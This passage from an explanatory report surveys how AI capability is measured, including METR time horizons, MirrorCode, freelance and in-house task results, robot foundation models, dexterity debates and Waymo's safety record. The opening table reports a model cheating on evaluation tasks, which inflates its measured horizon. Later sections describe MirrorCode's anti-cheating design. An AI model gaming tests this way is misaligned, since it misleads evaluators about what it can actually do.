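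| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. That is 16 months of progress at the recent pace, or 32 months at the original seven-month pace. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks, so the upper end of that range exceeds five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

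### Comparing reasoning, computer use and driving

All of METR's own tasks involve software or research. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other fields, using published results from nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving. METR chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading models and some indication of how long each task takes a person.

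Most benchmarks report only an overall percentage, which is not enough to work out both h and β. Where scores were available for individual tasks or difficulty levels, METR estimated both. Otherwise, it assumed that β was 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce the published score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave estimates that were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two. It was less accurate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where success declines much more steeply with length, and made growth there look faster than it was.

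| Field | Tests | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and code | Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Separate method | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Not meaningful | – |

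METR could not give a time horizon for video because longer videos are not much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on those of 30 to 60 minutes. A question about a long video may depend on only two or three moments, so the number of steps needed to answer it does not grow with the video's length. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job also did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

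A doubling time of 20 months means that driving improved by about 52% a year, roughly as fast as AI chip performance per dollar. At that rate, a 64-fold improvement takes ten years, compared with two years for a field that doubles every four months.

METR found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its own caveats limit this finding. The comparison included only one field with very short horizons, computer use, so it is weak evidence on whether weak fields usually catch up. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that the tests hardly cover. Many of the horizons were longer or shorter than any task in the benchmark used to estimate them. Fast fields may also be overrepresented, because researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. A field with no progress for ten years would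 probably have had no suitable benchmark to include.

### Computer use since 2025

In OSWorld, an agent sees the screen as an image and operates ordinary programs with a mouse and keyboard. In WebArena, it works on websites and can read the underlying structure of the page as text. In March 2025, the best horizons on both were around two minutes. The OSWorld paper had traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggested that better tools might close much of the gap. But clicking accuracy does not easily explain the equally poor results on WebArena.

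METR estimated that computer use was about two years behind reasoning and code. This matches the fiftyfold gap, which takes 5.6 doublings to close, or almost two years at four months each. If the lag has stayed the same, the best agents in late 2026 should have a horizon of roughly an hour on computer use, about what Claude Sonnet 3.7 had on software in early 2025.

OSWorld is a poor test of that estimate, because most of its tasks take a person only a few minutes. People completed only 72% of the tasks, so some of the agents' remaining failures may be due more to the tasks than to the agents. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model sets a new frontier in computer and browser use. That ranks the model ahead of others but does not show how long a task it can complete.

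### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI and METR released *MirrorCode* in June 2026 to test AI on much longer software projects. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters, which run code written in a programming language. The agent can run the original program as often as it likes and see its output. It also has the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access.

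A solution counts only if its output exactly matches the original program's on every test, and each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent, so it cannot pass by storing a table of known answers. Epoch AI also scores the code on a separate system without the original program, which stops an agent from running the original and returning its output. When the researchers explicitly told an agent to cheat, it failed under the current set-up.

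Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per attempt, even on tasks that would take a person weeks. MirrorCode's public ranking allows seven days and 10 billion tokens. One run in the original study lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the work would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but the strict standard requires passing all of them.

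The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, but every model failed the most complex programs. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Some of the programs' code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains the results, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild some they had memorised.

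Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, several times the horizon METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version. This may be partly because MirrorCode gives the agent an unusually good specification. The agent can run the original program whenever it is unsure what its own version should do, whereas engineers building something new have no finished program to consult.

### Freelance projects

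*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. Each agent receives the client's brief and files. Because no program can score the work, human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good as the freelancer's.

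In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the leading score roughly doubled with a single model.

The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%. The failure rate may matter more to a client who has to check every delivery. The agent also starts with a complete brief, so the index doesn't test whether it can find out what the client wants, which is much of a freelancer's job.

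### Tasks that are cheap to score

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly and cheaply. Most benchmarks also consist of such tasks, because human judging is slow and expensive. Critics therefore argue that benchmarks overstate general progress. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI documents a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

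There is good evidence that models perform worse on such work. METR found that agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole than when it relies on automatic tests. For its November 2026 update, it asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Surge AI, which sells training data and tests to AI companies, reports a similar weakness in professional tax work. In its *DAYJOB*, agents must study clients' records and notice problems the clients may have missed. The best model passes 10.8% of attempts, and a pass requires meeting 95% of the marking criteria.

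AI companies have also begun to publish data on their own work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how its agents perform on tasks from its researchers. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models.

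*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data, and similar data from Google, with what benchmarks would predict. Naam's figures imply that the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The horizons predicted for the same models from Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

The 80% threshold probably exaggerates the gap. If OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of two- to four-hour tasks, their 50% horizon must be about two or three hours, more than ten times their 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the ratio is about five. Critics of Naam's article have suggested that some of the companies' tasks are impossible, which would produce this pattern. If 15% of tasks were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR screens its tasks for such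 faults, but they are common in real work, and an employee would often notice them and ask. The low 80% figure is therefore not only an artefact of faulty tasks.

It is much less certain whether progress on this work is also slower. The Remote Labor Index relies on human judges, and its top score has risen very quickly. METR now rates the best models' evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although its staff would not yet use them. However, Naam reports that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, though this covers only four months at one company.

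METR said in 2025 that it did not know whether AI performance on real work lags behind benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves at a lower rate. A constant gap of 33- to 41-fold is a little over five doublings, which would delay a given ability by about a year and a half at the recent pace, or three years at the original one. If performance on real work improves at a lower rate, the gap widens every year and the benchmark trend cannot be used to predict when the ability will arrive.

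## Laboratory tests of robots

Testing a robot takes more effort than testing software because the robot works in real time and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* adds that both robot hardware and large-scale simulation are expensive. Most results therefore come from developers testing their own robots, often with only tens or hundreds of attempts.

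Most of the systems that laboratories test are now robot foundation models, which developers train on data from many sources and then adapt to particular robots and tasks.

### From camera images to movements

The most common type of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model. Its developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can recognise a fridge and interpret the word "open". They then train it on recordings of robots at work. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a model of this type from the American company Physical Intelligence. It controls a robot in a loop:

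1. The model receives recent images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and a written instruction, such as "clean the kitchen".
2. A second model breaks the instruction into steps, such as "open the fridge door". A third can generate a picture of the scene as it should look after the step. The picture supplies details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the handle.
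3. The largest part of the main model, with four billion parameters, interprets the images and text. A smaller part with 860 million parameters, the "action expert", produces a short series of movements.
4. The robot carries out the first of these movements, at 20 or 50 commands a second, and the loop starts again with new images.

The model learns by imitation. Training adjusts its parameters, θ, to maximise the average of log π_θ(a | o, C), where π_θ(a | o, C) is the probability the model gives to a, the robot's next movement in a recording, given the recent observations o and the prompt C.

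Simple imitation fails when recordings differ, because it averages them. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the cup. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them into one complete movement, a technique called flow matching. Bad recordings cause a similar problem, so Ai and colleagues labelled recordings with their speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. At run time, the operator can ask for fast, high-quality work. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings kept improving the model trained with these labels, but could make a model trained without the labels worse.

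### Adapting a model to a task

Developers usually teach a robot model a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of that task. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that a person first guides the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, based on the robot's own practice attempts. The company Sunday instead records people wearing a sensor glove, and says it can convert 90% of these recordings into equivalent robot data.

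Broad training before fine-tuning seems to help. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), cites a Toyota Research Institute comparison with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. A fine-tuned foundation model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

Training on web data helps most with transfer, the ability to handle places, objects or tasks not seen in training. When Physical Intelligence retrained an earlier model, π0.5, without web data, its success rate fell from 83% to 82% with familiar objects and from 94% to 74% with unfamiliar ones.

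### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain looked for the best robot of any shape on each of 14 tasks. They excluded robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which rules out most industrial robots in use today. They use "early research" to mean that robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Limited in lab" means that robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "validated in lab" means that they have shown most of the required skills with reasonable reliability. "Pilot" means that robots are in real use within a limited area or scope, and "production" means that they are in use as an established commercial service.

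| Task | Best result by February 2026 | Speed against a human | Evidence of transfer | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Positioned identical planks while a person drove the screws | Not given | None | Early research |
| Cook simple meals | Grilled meat, made a sandwich; no pasta or salad | 1.7–2.5 times slower | None | Early research |
| Connect cables inside a PC | 100% with four rigid connectors, outside a PC case | 27 seconds per connector | Not given | Limited in lab |
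| Insert small objects | 83% threading shoelaces | 3–5 times slower | None | Limited in lab |
| Water plants | Whole task, with spills | Up to 2 times slower | None | Limited in lab |
| Clean a kitchen | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces; never the whole job | From 40% to over 4 times slower | New homes, for some parts | Limited in lab |
| Take out the trash | Carried a bag out; no robot closed one | About 10 times slower | None | Limited in lab |
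| Sort packages | 95% in a one-hour unedited video | 4 times slower | None | Validated in lab |
| Fold laundry | 99.4% on napkins, 95% on T-shirts and shorts | 1.7–20 times slower | New homes and garments | Validated in lab |
| Tidy a bedroom | All parts, but often not at the first try | Slow; videos sped up as much as tenfold | New homes and objects | Validated in lab |
| Transport a person in a building | Wheelchairs moving between airport floors | Lift use at least 5 times slower | Largely untested | Pilot |
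| Deliver food | Paid deliveries in small zones | Drones fast, wheeled robots about 7 km/h | Small zones only | Pilot |
| Pick warehouse items | Over 99% | Close to human | Thousands of object types | Production |
| Navigate underwater | Commercial inspections at depths down to 300 metres | Not given | Works in uncontrolled waters | Production |

The review concludes that the ability to transfer skills to new settings, more than speed, separates demonstrations from everyday use. Warehouse picking works because the company can arrange the building around the robot. Navigation works because small errors rarely matter. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when grasping a glass. Homes differ from one another and keep changing, so a household robot that needs retraining for each new set of pans is of little use.

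The argument that slow robots can still be useful is stronger for homes than for factories. A household robot can work while its owner is out, so it may not matter even if it is five times slower than a person. In a factory, a robot working 20 hours a day can be up to 2.5 times slower than a person and still match the output of an eight-hour shift. The package-sorting robot was four times slower, so it would take 1.6 of them to replace one worker, and they would have to be cheap enough to justify that.

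On the weaker tasks, robots are also unreliable with objects they have practised on, so transfer to new objects is not the only problem. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its model on a set of difficult chores, such as unlocking a door with a key. It fine-tuned the model on less than nine hours of data for most of them, and the average success rate was only about 52%.

### Folding laundry in unfamiliar homes

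Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (July 2026) reports the largest later test in a household setting. The ACT-2 model controls Sunday's wheeled robot, Memo. It had received no data from the test homes or their clothes, and it succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold a garment (99.1%). The garments lay crumpled in baskets, in piles on a bed or on the floor, and an attempt counted as a success if the robot folded and stacked the garment without help.

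Sunday set its grading rules beforehand, had a second person review every grade and published the videos. About 98% of the finished folds had at most one flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line. The test covered nine types of garment, from shorts (98 out of 98) to blouses (18 out of 19), but excluded socks, bras and underwear.

Sunday's own staff ran and graded the test. The company gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, which is correct if the attempts were independent. But it breaks the results down by garment, starting position and sheet colour, not by home. If the failures were concentrated in a few homes, some customers would see a success rate well below 99.1%.

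With a success rate of 99.1% per garment, the robot would finish a basket of 20 without a failure about 84% of the time. A basket would take about 46 minutes at the robot's average of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment.

Sunday also tested how transfer depends on the amount of broad training. It applied the same fine-tuning to models with different amounts of this training, then tested each model 50 times in familiar conditions and 50 times in unfamiliar ones.

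| Share of broad training data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the clearest evidence here that a robot's success in its own laboratory can be almost useless for predicting its performance elsewhere. The last row is less conclusive, because a robot that succeeds in 50 out of 50 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 6%. The quality of the data mattered as well as the amount. In a separate comparison, a model trained on an eighth of the data, selected for quality, succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for one trained on a random half.

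Progress in folding has come from reliability and transfer, not speed. Michigan Public (2022) reported that SpeedFolding, a two-armed research robot, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour with a 93% success rate, compared with three to six an hour for earlier systems. ACT-2 folds about 26 an hour, but its failure rate is roughly an eighth of SpeedFolding's. This would mean the failure rate halved every 15 months, although the estimate uses only two data points and the later test was harder.

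A robot's results on one chore are weak evidence of how well it does housework in general. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put robots' failure rate on household tasks at about 88%. Sunday says its model is also learning to vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee, but the company has not yet tested these skills to the same standard.

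### Tasks outside the training data

ACT-2 folded new clothes in new places, but it had been trained to fold. Ai and colleagues tested a harder kind of transfer by giving π0.7 tasks for which they had deliberately collected no data.

In one test, the model π0.7 had to fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its folding data came from much smaller and lighter robots. Ten operators with an average of 375 hours of practice controlling robots remotely also tried to fold shirts with the large arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. In the training data, people had tilted the small robot's gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

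Longer tasks were harder. Told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave it instructions one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used these spoken instructions to train the model that breaks tasks into steps. After this training, which required no new recordings of movements, the robot performed about as well on its own as it had with the person's instructions.

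π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot. At a 70% success rate, it fails more than 30 times as often as ACT-2, so transfer to a new task is still much less reliable than transfer to a new home.

It is also hard to establish that a task is new. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found that its data contained two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. It also found some relevant material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be recombining familiar skills, but argue that this is what makes it useful. In a further experiment that supports their argument, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data reduced success on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

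### Independent comparisons

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) divides transfer into separate kinds that researchers can test one at a time. In its case studies, openly available models often struggled with changes in meaning, despite training on internet-scale language data. This result is a reason to doubt that web training alone solves the problem of transfer.

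RoboArena is an attempt at a shared test on real robots. As *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains, developers submit a policy (the program that chooses a robot's movements) to a service run by the research community. Volunteers compare policies in pairs, and the results give each policy an Elo rating, as in chess. This needs fewer expensive trials than measuring every policy on every task. However, the ratings rank the policies without showing how often any of them succeeds.

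Teams can also manipulate such rankings. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. A team could abandon comparisons that were going badly for its own policy.

### Language models that program robots

General-purpose language models can also operate robots by writing software for them. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams for *Project Fetch* (2025). Each team had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude.

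In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone. A researcher connected the laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands. The tasks included connecting to the camera and the laser scanner, tracking the robot's position and detecting the ball.

| Tasks | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
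|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five timed tasks | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Fetching the ball autonomously | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The times for Claude are averages of three trials, while each human team did the tasks once. The roughly twentyfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, could not get past connecting to the robot on its own. But the timed tasks consisted of programming, which the robot's manufacturer had made easier by supplying the hardware and basic controls. Claude still failed the one task that required controlled contact with an object. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but could not correct its course well enough. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed the robot to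 fetch, so the hardware was good enough.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models control a robot's movements. When the models directed a simulated robot arm one movement at a time, even the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model. On most tasks, this combination did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, but the strongest language models helped it with tasks it could not do alone.

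Language models are currently too slow to control a legged robot directly. Balancing requires about 83 commands a second, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers had to pause the simulation between commands to test them.

### Walking and manipulation

Walking has improved much faster than manipulation, the handling of objects. Brooks gives a history of both in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Waseda University in Tokyo built its first full humanoid, WABOT-1, in the early 1970s, after years of work on two-legged walking. By early 2026, one of Unitree's humanoids had walked through snow at −47°C for several hours, and most commercial four-legged robots had ready-made walking controllers. The dominant robot hand is still the two-fingered gripper of the mid-1960s, and all the arms in the π0.7 experiments used two-fingered grippers.

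Simulation accounts for much of the difference. A developer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and let them fall without breaking anything. The computer can score each attempt by checking whether the robot stayed upright and how far it moved. The developer can also vary the robot's weight and the friction of the floor, so that the controller learns to cope with differences between the simulation and the real machine. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours and a graphics processor to train walking controllers this way. The best models trained competent controllers for a four-legged robot, but none could make a humanoid stand up from the ground.

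Manipulation is harder to simulate accurately. A walking robot mostly touches the ground, and a foot that lands two centimetres off target usually does no harm. But a hand touches objects that slip, bend or crumple, and a similar error can make a key miss its lock. An accurate simulation would have to reproduce the stiffness of each cable and the friction of each fabric. Rivière and Denain also report that simulation results carry over to the real world more reliably for navigation than for manipulation.

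Acrobatics can make robots look more capable than they are. A rehearsed dance or somersault on a flat stage requires strong motors and fast balance control, but the robot doesn't have to identify or handle anything. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) does not count such routines as practical work. The World Humanoid Robot Games are a better test because spectators also see the failures. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) found impressive feats and many spectacular failures in videos of the recent games.

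Safety has also improved less than walking ability. Brooks explains that human legs are springy and reuse energy from one step to the next, while humanoids have stiff legs and powerful motors that add energy whenever the robot starts to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its legs can hit a bystander hard. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so a full-sized humanoid may be dangerous even if a small one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it walks.

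### Human and robot hands

Robot hands now match the human hand on some individual measures, but Newman finds that none comes close to matching all of them together.

| Property | Human hand | Best robot hands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | About two dozen directions of movement | Up to 27 |
| Strength | Grips heavy tools but can also pick up a match | No hand combines human strength with human flexibility and sensitivity |
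| Durability | Decades of daily use, and heals | Jointed fingers wear out too soon for most industrial work |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors, roughly 1,000 in each fingertip | Some fingertips have thousands of sensors, but these don't survive heavy use |

A hand has little room for the parts that provide these properties. Most of the muscles that close a person's fingers are in the forearm and pull on tendons. A robot designer can likewise put motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, but the cables stretch and wear. Motors inside the hand have to be small and geared, and friction in the gears makes light contact harder to detect. More joints also mean more parts that can break. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers with enough strength, robustness and working life for industrial use.

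Counting sensors also understates what touch does, because fingertips have several kinds of receptors. Some respond to gentle pressure and others to the stretching of the skin. A third kind detects the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. A robot fingertip with a thousand pressure sensors could still miss these vibrations.

Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table and took four times as long, but she managed to light one using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. The experiment shows that touch makes fine work much faster and more reliable, but it does not show that such work is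 impossible without touch.

### Will today's humanoids learn dexterity?

Brooks, a former MIT professor, has built robots since the 1970s, and his company now makes wheeled warehouse robots. He argues that today's humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well, no matter how much companies spend on training them.

Supporters of that training point to the success of large neural networks in recognising speech, labelling images and writing text. Brooks replies that these networks learned from signals that engineers had already put into a suitable form. Speech recognisers, for example, usually receive sound split into short frames and frequency bands, using methods that come partly from telephone research into what listeners need to hear. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch. Since human dexterity depends on touch, Brooks argues, companies that train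 robots on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data.

He also thinks they are teaching the wrong thing. A typical policy maps current sensor readings to the robot's immediate action. People seem to follow a plan for handling an object and use touch to adjust it as they go. A robot might therefore have to learn both the plan and how touch should change it.

In his 2026 predictions, Brooks expects usable robot dexterity to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he says it may improve markedly by then. He is confident that companies have the wrong data and the wrong target, but less sure that learning is the wrong approach.

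The companies disagree about training data. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, argues that its robots see and move much as people do, so they can learn directly from everyday video. Holson, who works with Brooks, published a list of 15 chores for humanoids, some of which he thought would require a sense of force. Within months, Physical Intelligence reported solving a series of these tasks by fine-tuning its latest model. The robot turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

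That result refutes the claim that these tasks require touch, but not the prediction that dexterity will stay far below human level. The robot was about five times slower than a person with the key, and Physical Intelligence did not show it opening other locks. ACT-2's success does not refute that prediction either. Holson, in a passage Brooks quotes, had already observed that folding towels and T-shirts needs only a pinching grip, a camera and precision of one to three centimetres.

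A stronger challenge may come from the battery maker CATL. Rivière and Denain report that CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs, and that it claims 99% reliability at human speed. Brooks expected the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. If CATL's robots are profitable, he was wrong about that date. But they repeat a single operation, whereas general dexterity would require handling many objects they had never practised with.

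### How to read a demonstration video

If a robot succeeds only 10% of the time, a company that films 20 attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success. Frequent cuts are a warning sign because they can hide failures and human help. Sped-up video can also make a robot look faster than it is, and some of the bedroom-tidying videos in Epoch AI's review ran at up to ten times normal speed.

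Viewers also need to know whether a person is controlling the robot. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that humanoid makers publish videos of autonomous manipulation, but that people remotely operate the robots in every live demonstration of manipulation. Epoch AI's reviewers noticed that 1X's household humanoid, Neo, did not appear to be autonomous when it watered plants.

Small details can reveal whether a robot has practised with the same objects. When Physical Intelligence showed a robot using a key, the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole. Rivière and Denain took this as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. It also helps to know how much training a robot needed. Google DeepMind's shoelace robot needed 2,000 training demonstrations to succeed 70% of the time on an easy version of the task, and with 3,000 it succeeded only 40% of the time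 on a messier version.

Sunday proposes that developers state with every result how well the robot performs, which objects and places the result covers, and how much extra data or adjustment each new site requires. Without the last two, a 99% success rate could refer to just one shirt on one table.

Long unedited runs provide better evidence, and viewers can use them to estimate a limit on the failure rate. If a robot succeeds n times in a row under constant conditions, its failure rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. A robot from Generalist folded 86 T-shirts in a row, which suggests a failure rate below about 3.5%. This limit applies only to similar shirts in a similar setting. An earlier Physical Intelligence model folded varied clothes in an unfamiliar home. According to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, that ability to handle new clothes and places is probably more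 impressive than Generalist's long run.

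## Records of machines and software in daily use

Machines in daily use run for years and encounter situations that nobody thought to include in laboratory tests, which end after a few hundred attempts under conditions the tester chose. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case.

### From one van to 4,500 robotaxis

In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres per hour. Google started its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles, 36 years after Dickmanns's drive. Brooks would consider that gap normal for a new kind of machine.

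Growth since then has been fast, but from a very small base. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. At the number of rides each car gave in early 2026, about 75 cars could have provided the 10,000 weekly rides of May 2023. eWeek calculated that Waymo could reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if the trend continued, but in February 2026 it gave about 400,000 a week.

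| Series | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides per week | 10,000 (May 2023) | 250,000 (April 2025) | 5 months |
| Rides per week | 250,000 (April 2025) | 500,000 (March 2026) | 11 months |
| Rides in California | September 2025 | 50% more (September 2026) | 21 months |
| Vehicles | 3,000 (February 2026) | 4,488 (November 2026) | 15 months |
| US cities | 6 (February 2026) | 15 (October 2026) | 6 months |
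| Total driverless miles | 1 million (early 2023) | 127 million (September 2025) | 4.5 months |
| Total driverless miles | 127 million (September 2025) | 271 million (June 2026) | 8 months |

Rides grew roughly exponentially at first, but the doubling time has since lengthened. Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November 2026 a spokesperson still put weekly rides at "over half a million", and the forecasting site FutureSearch estimates between 550,000 and 700,000. The doubling time for rides in California is close to the 20 months that METR estimated for Tesla's driving software, but METR measured the software's ability rather than demand for rides.

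A running total of miles makes growth look smoother than it is, because it keeps rising even when the fleet drives no more than it did the month before. It also includes miles driven without a rider. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analysed the state regulator's data for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 18% more miles in California than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of the miles had no rider on board. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing to serve new areas.

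Waymo wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to a report relayed in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Growth would have to speed up again, with the fleet doubling every six months from 4,488 cars in November 2026.

### Crash rates

Waymo compares the crash rates of its cars, over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with those of human drivers. It counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts the human rates to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

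| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo publishes these comparisons itself, but federal rules require it to report the crashes, and it lists them so that outsiders can repeat the analysis. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. It does not adjust the rate for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

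The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could be around three times as high, which would still be about 85% below the human rate.

Relative safety has changed little as the fleet has grown. Over the first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. After almost five times as many miles, the figures are 93% and 96%. Waymo has therefore expanded mainly by adding cars of similar relative safety, although it may have used improvements in driving to enter harder areas instead of lowering the crash rate. Minor collisions have become rarer. In California, where the regulator counts any contact, Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second.

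The human crash rates exclude freeways, where Waymo has had repeated trouble. It stopped freeway trips for more than two months in mid-2026. In November, California barred it from freeways because its cars had driven into work zones, and it paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). A software fault, unlike one person's bad driving habit, can affect every car that runs the software. Waymo's recall filings that month covered 4,488 vehicles.

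### Remote human help

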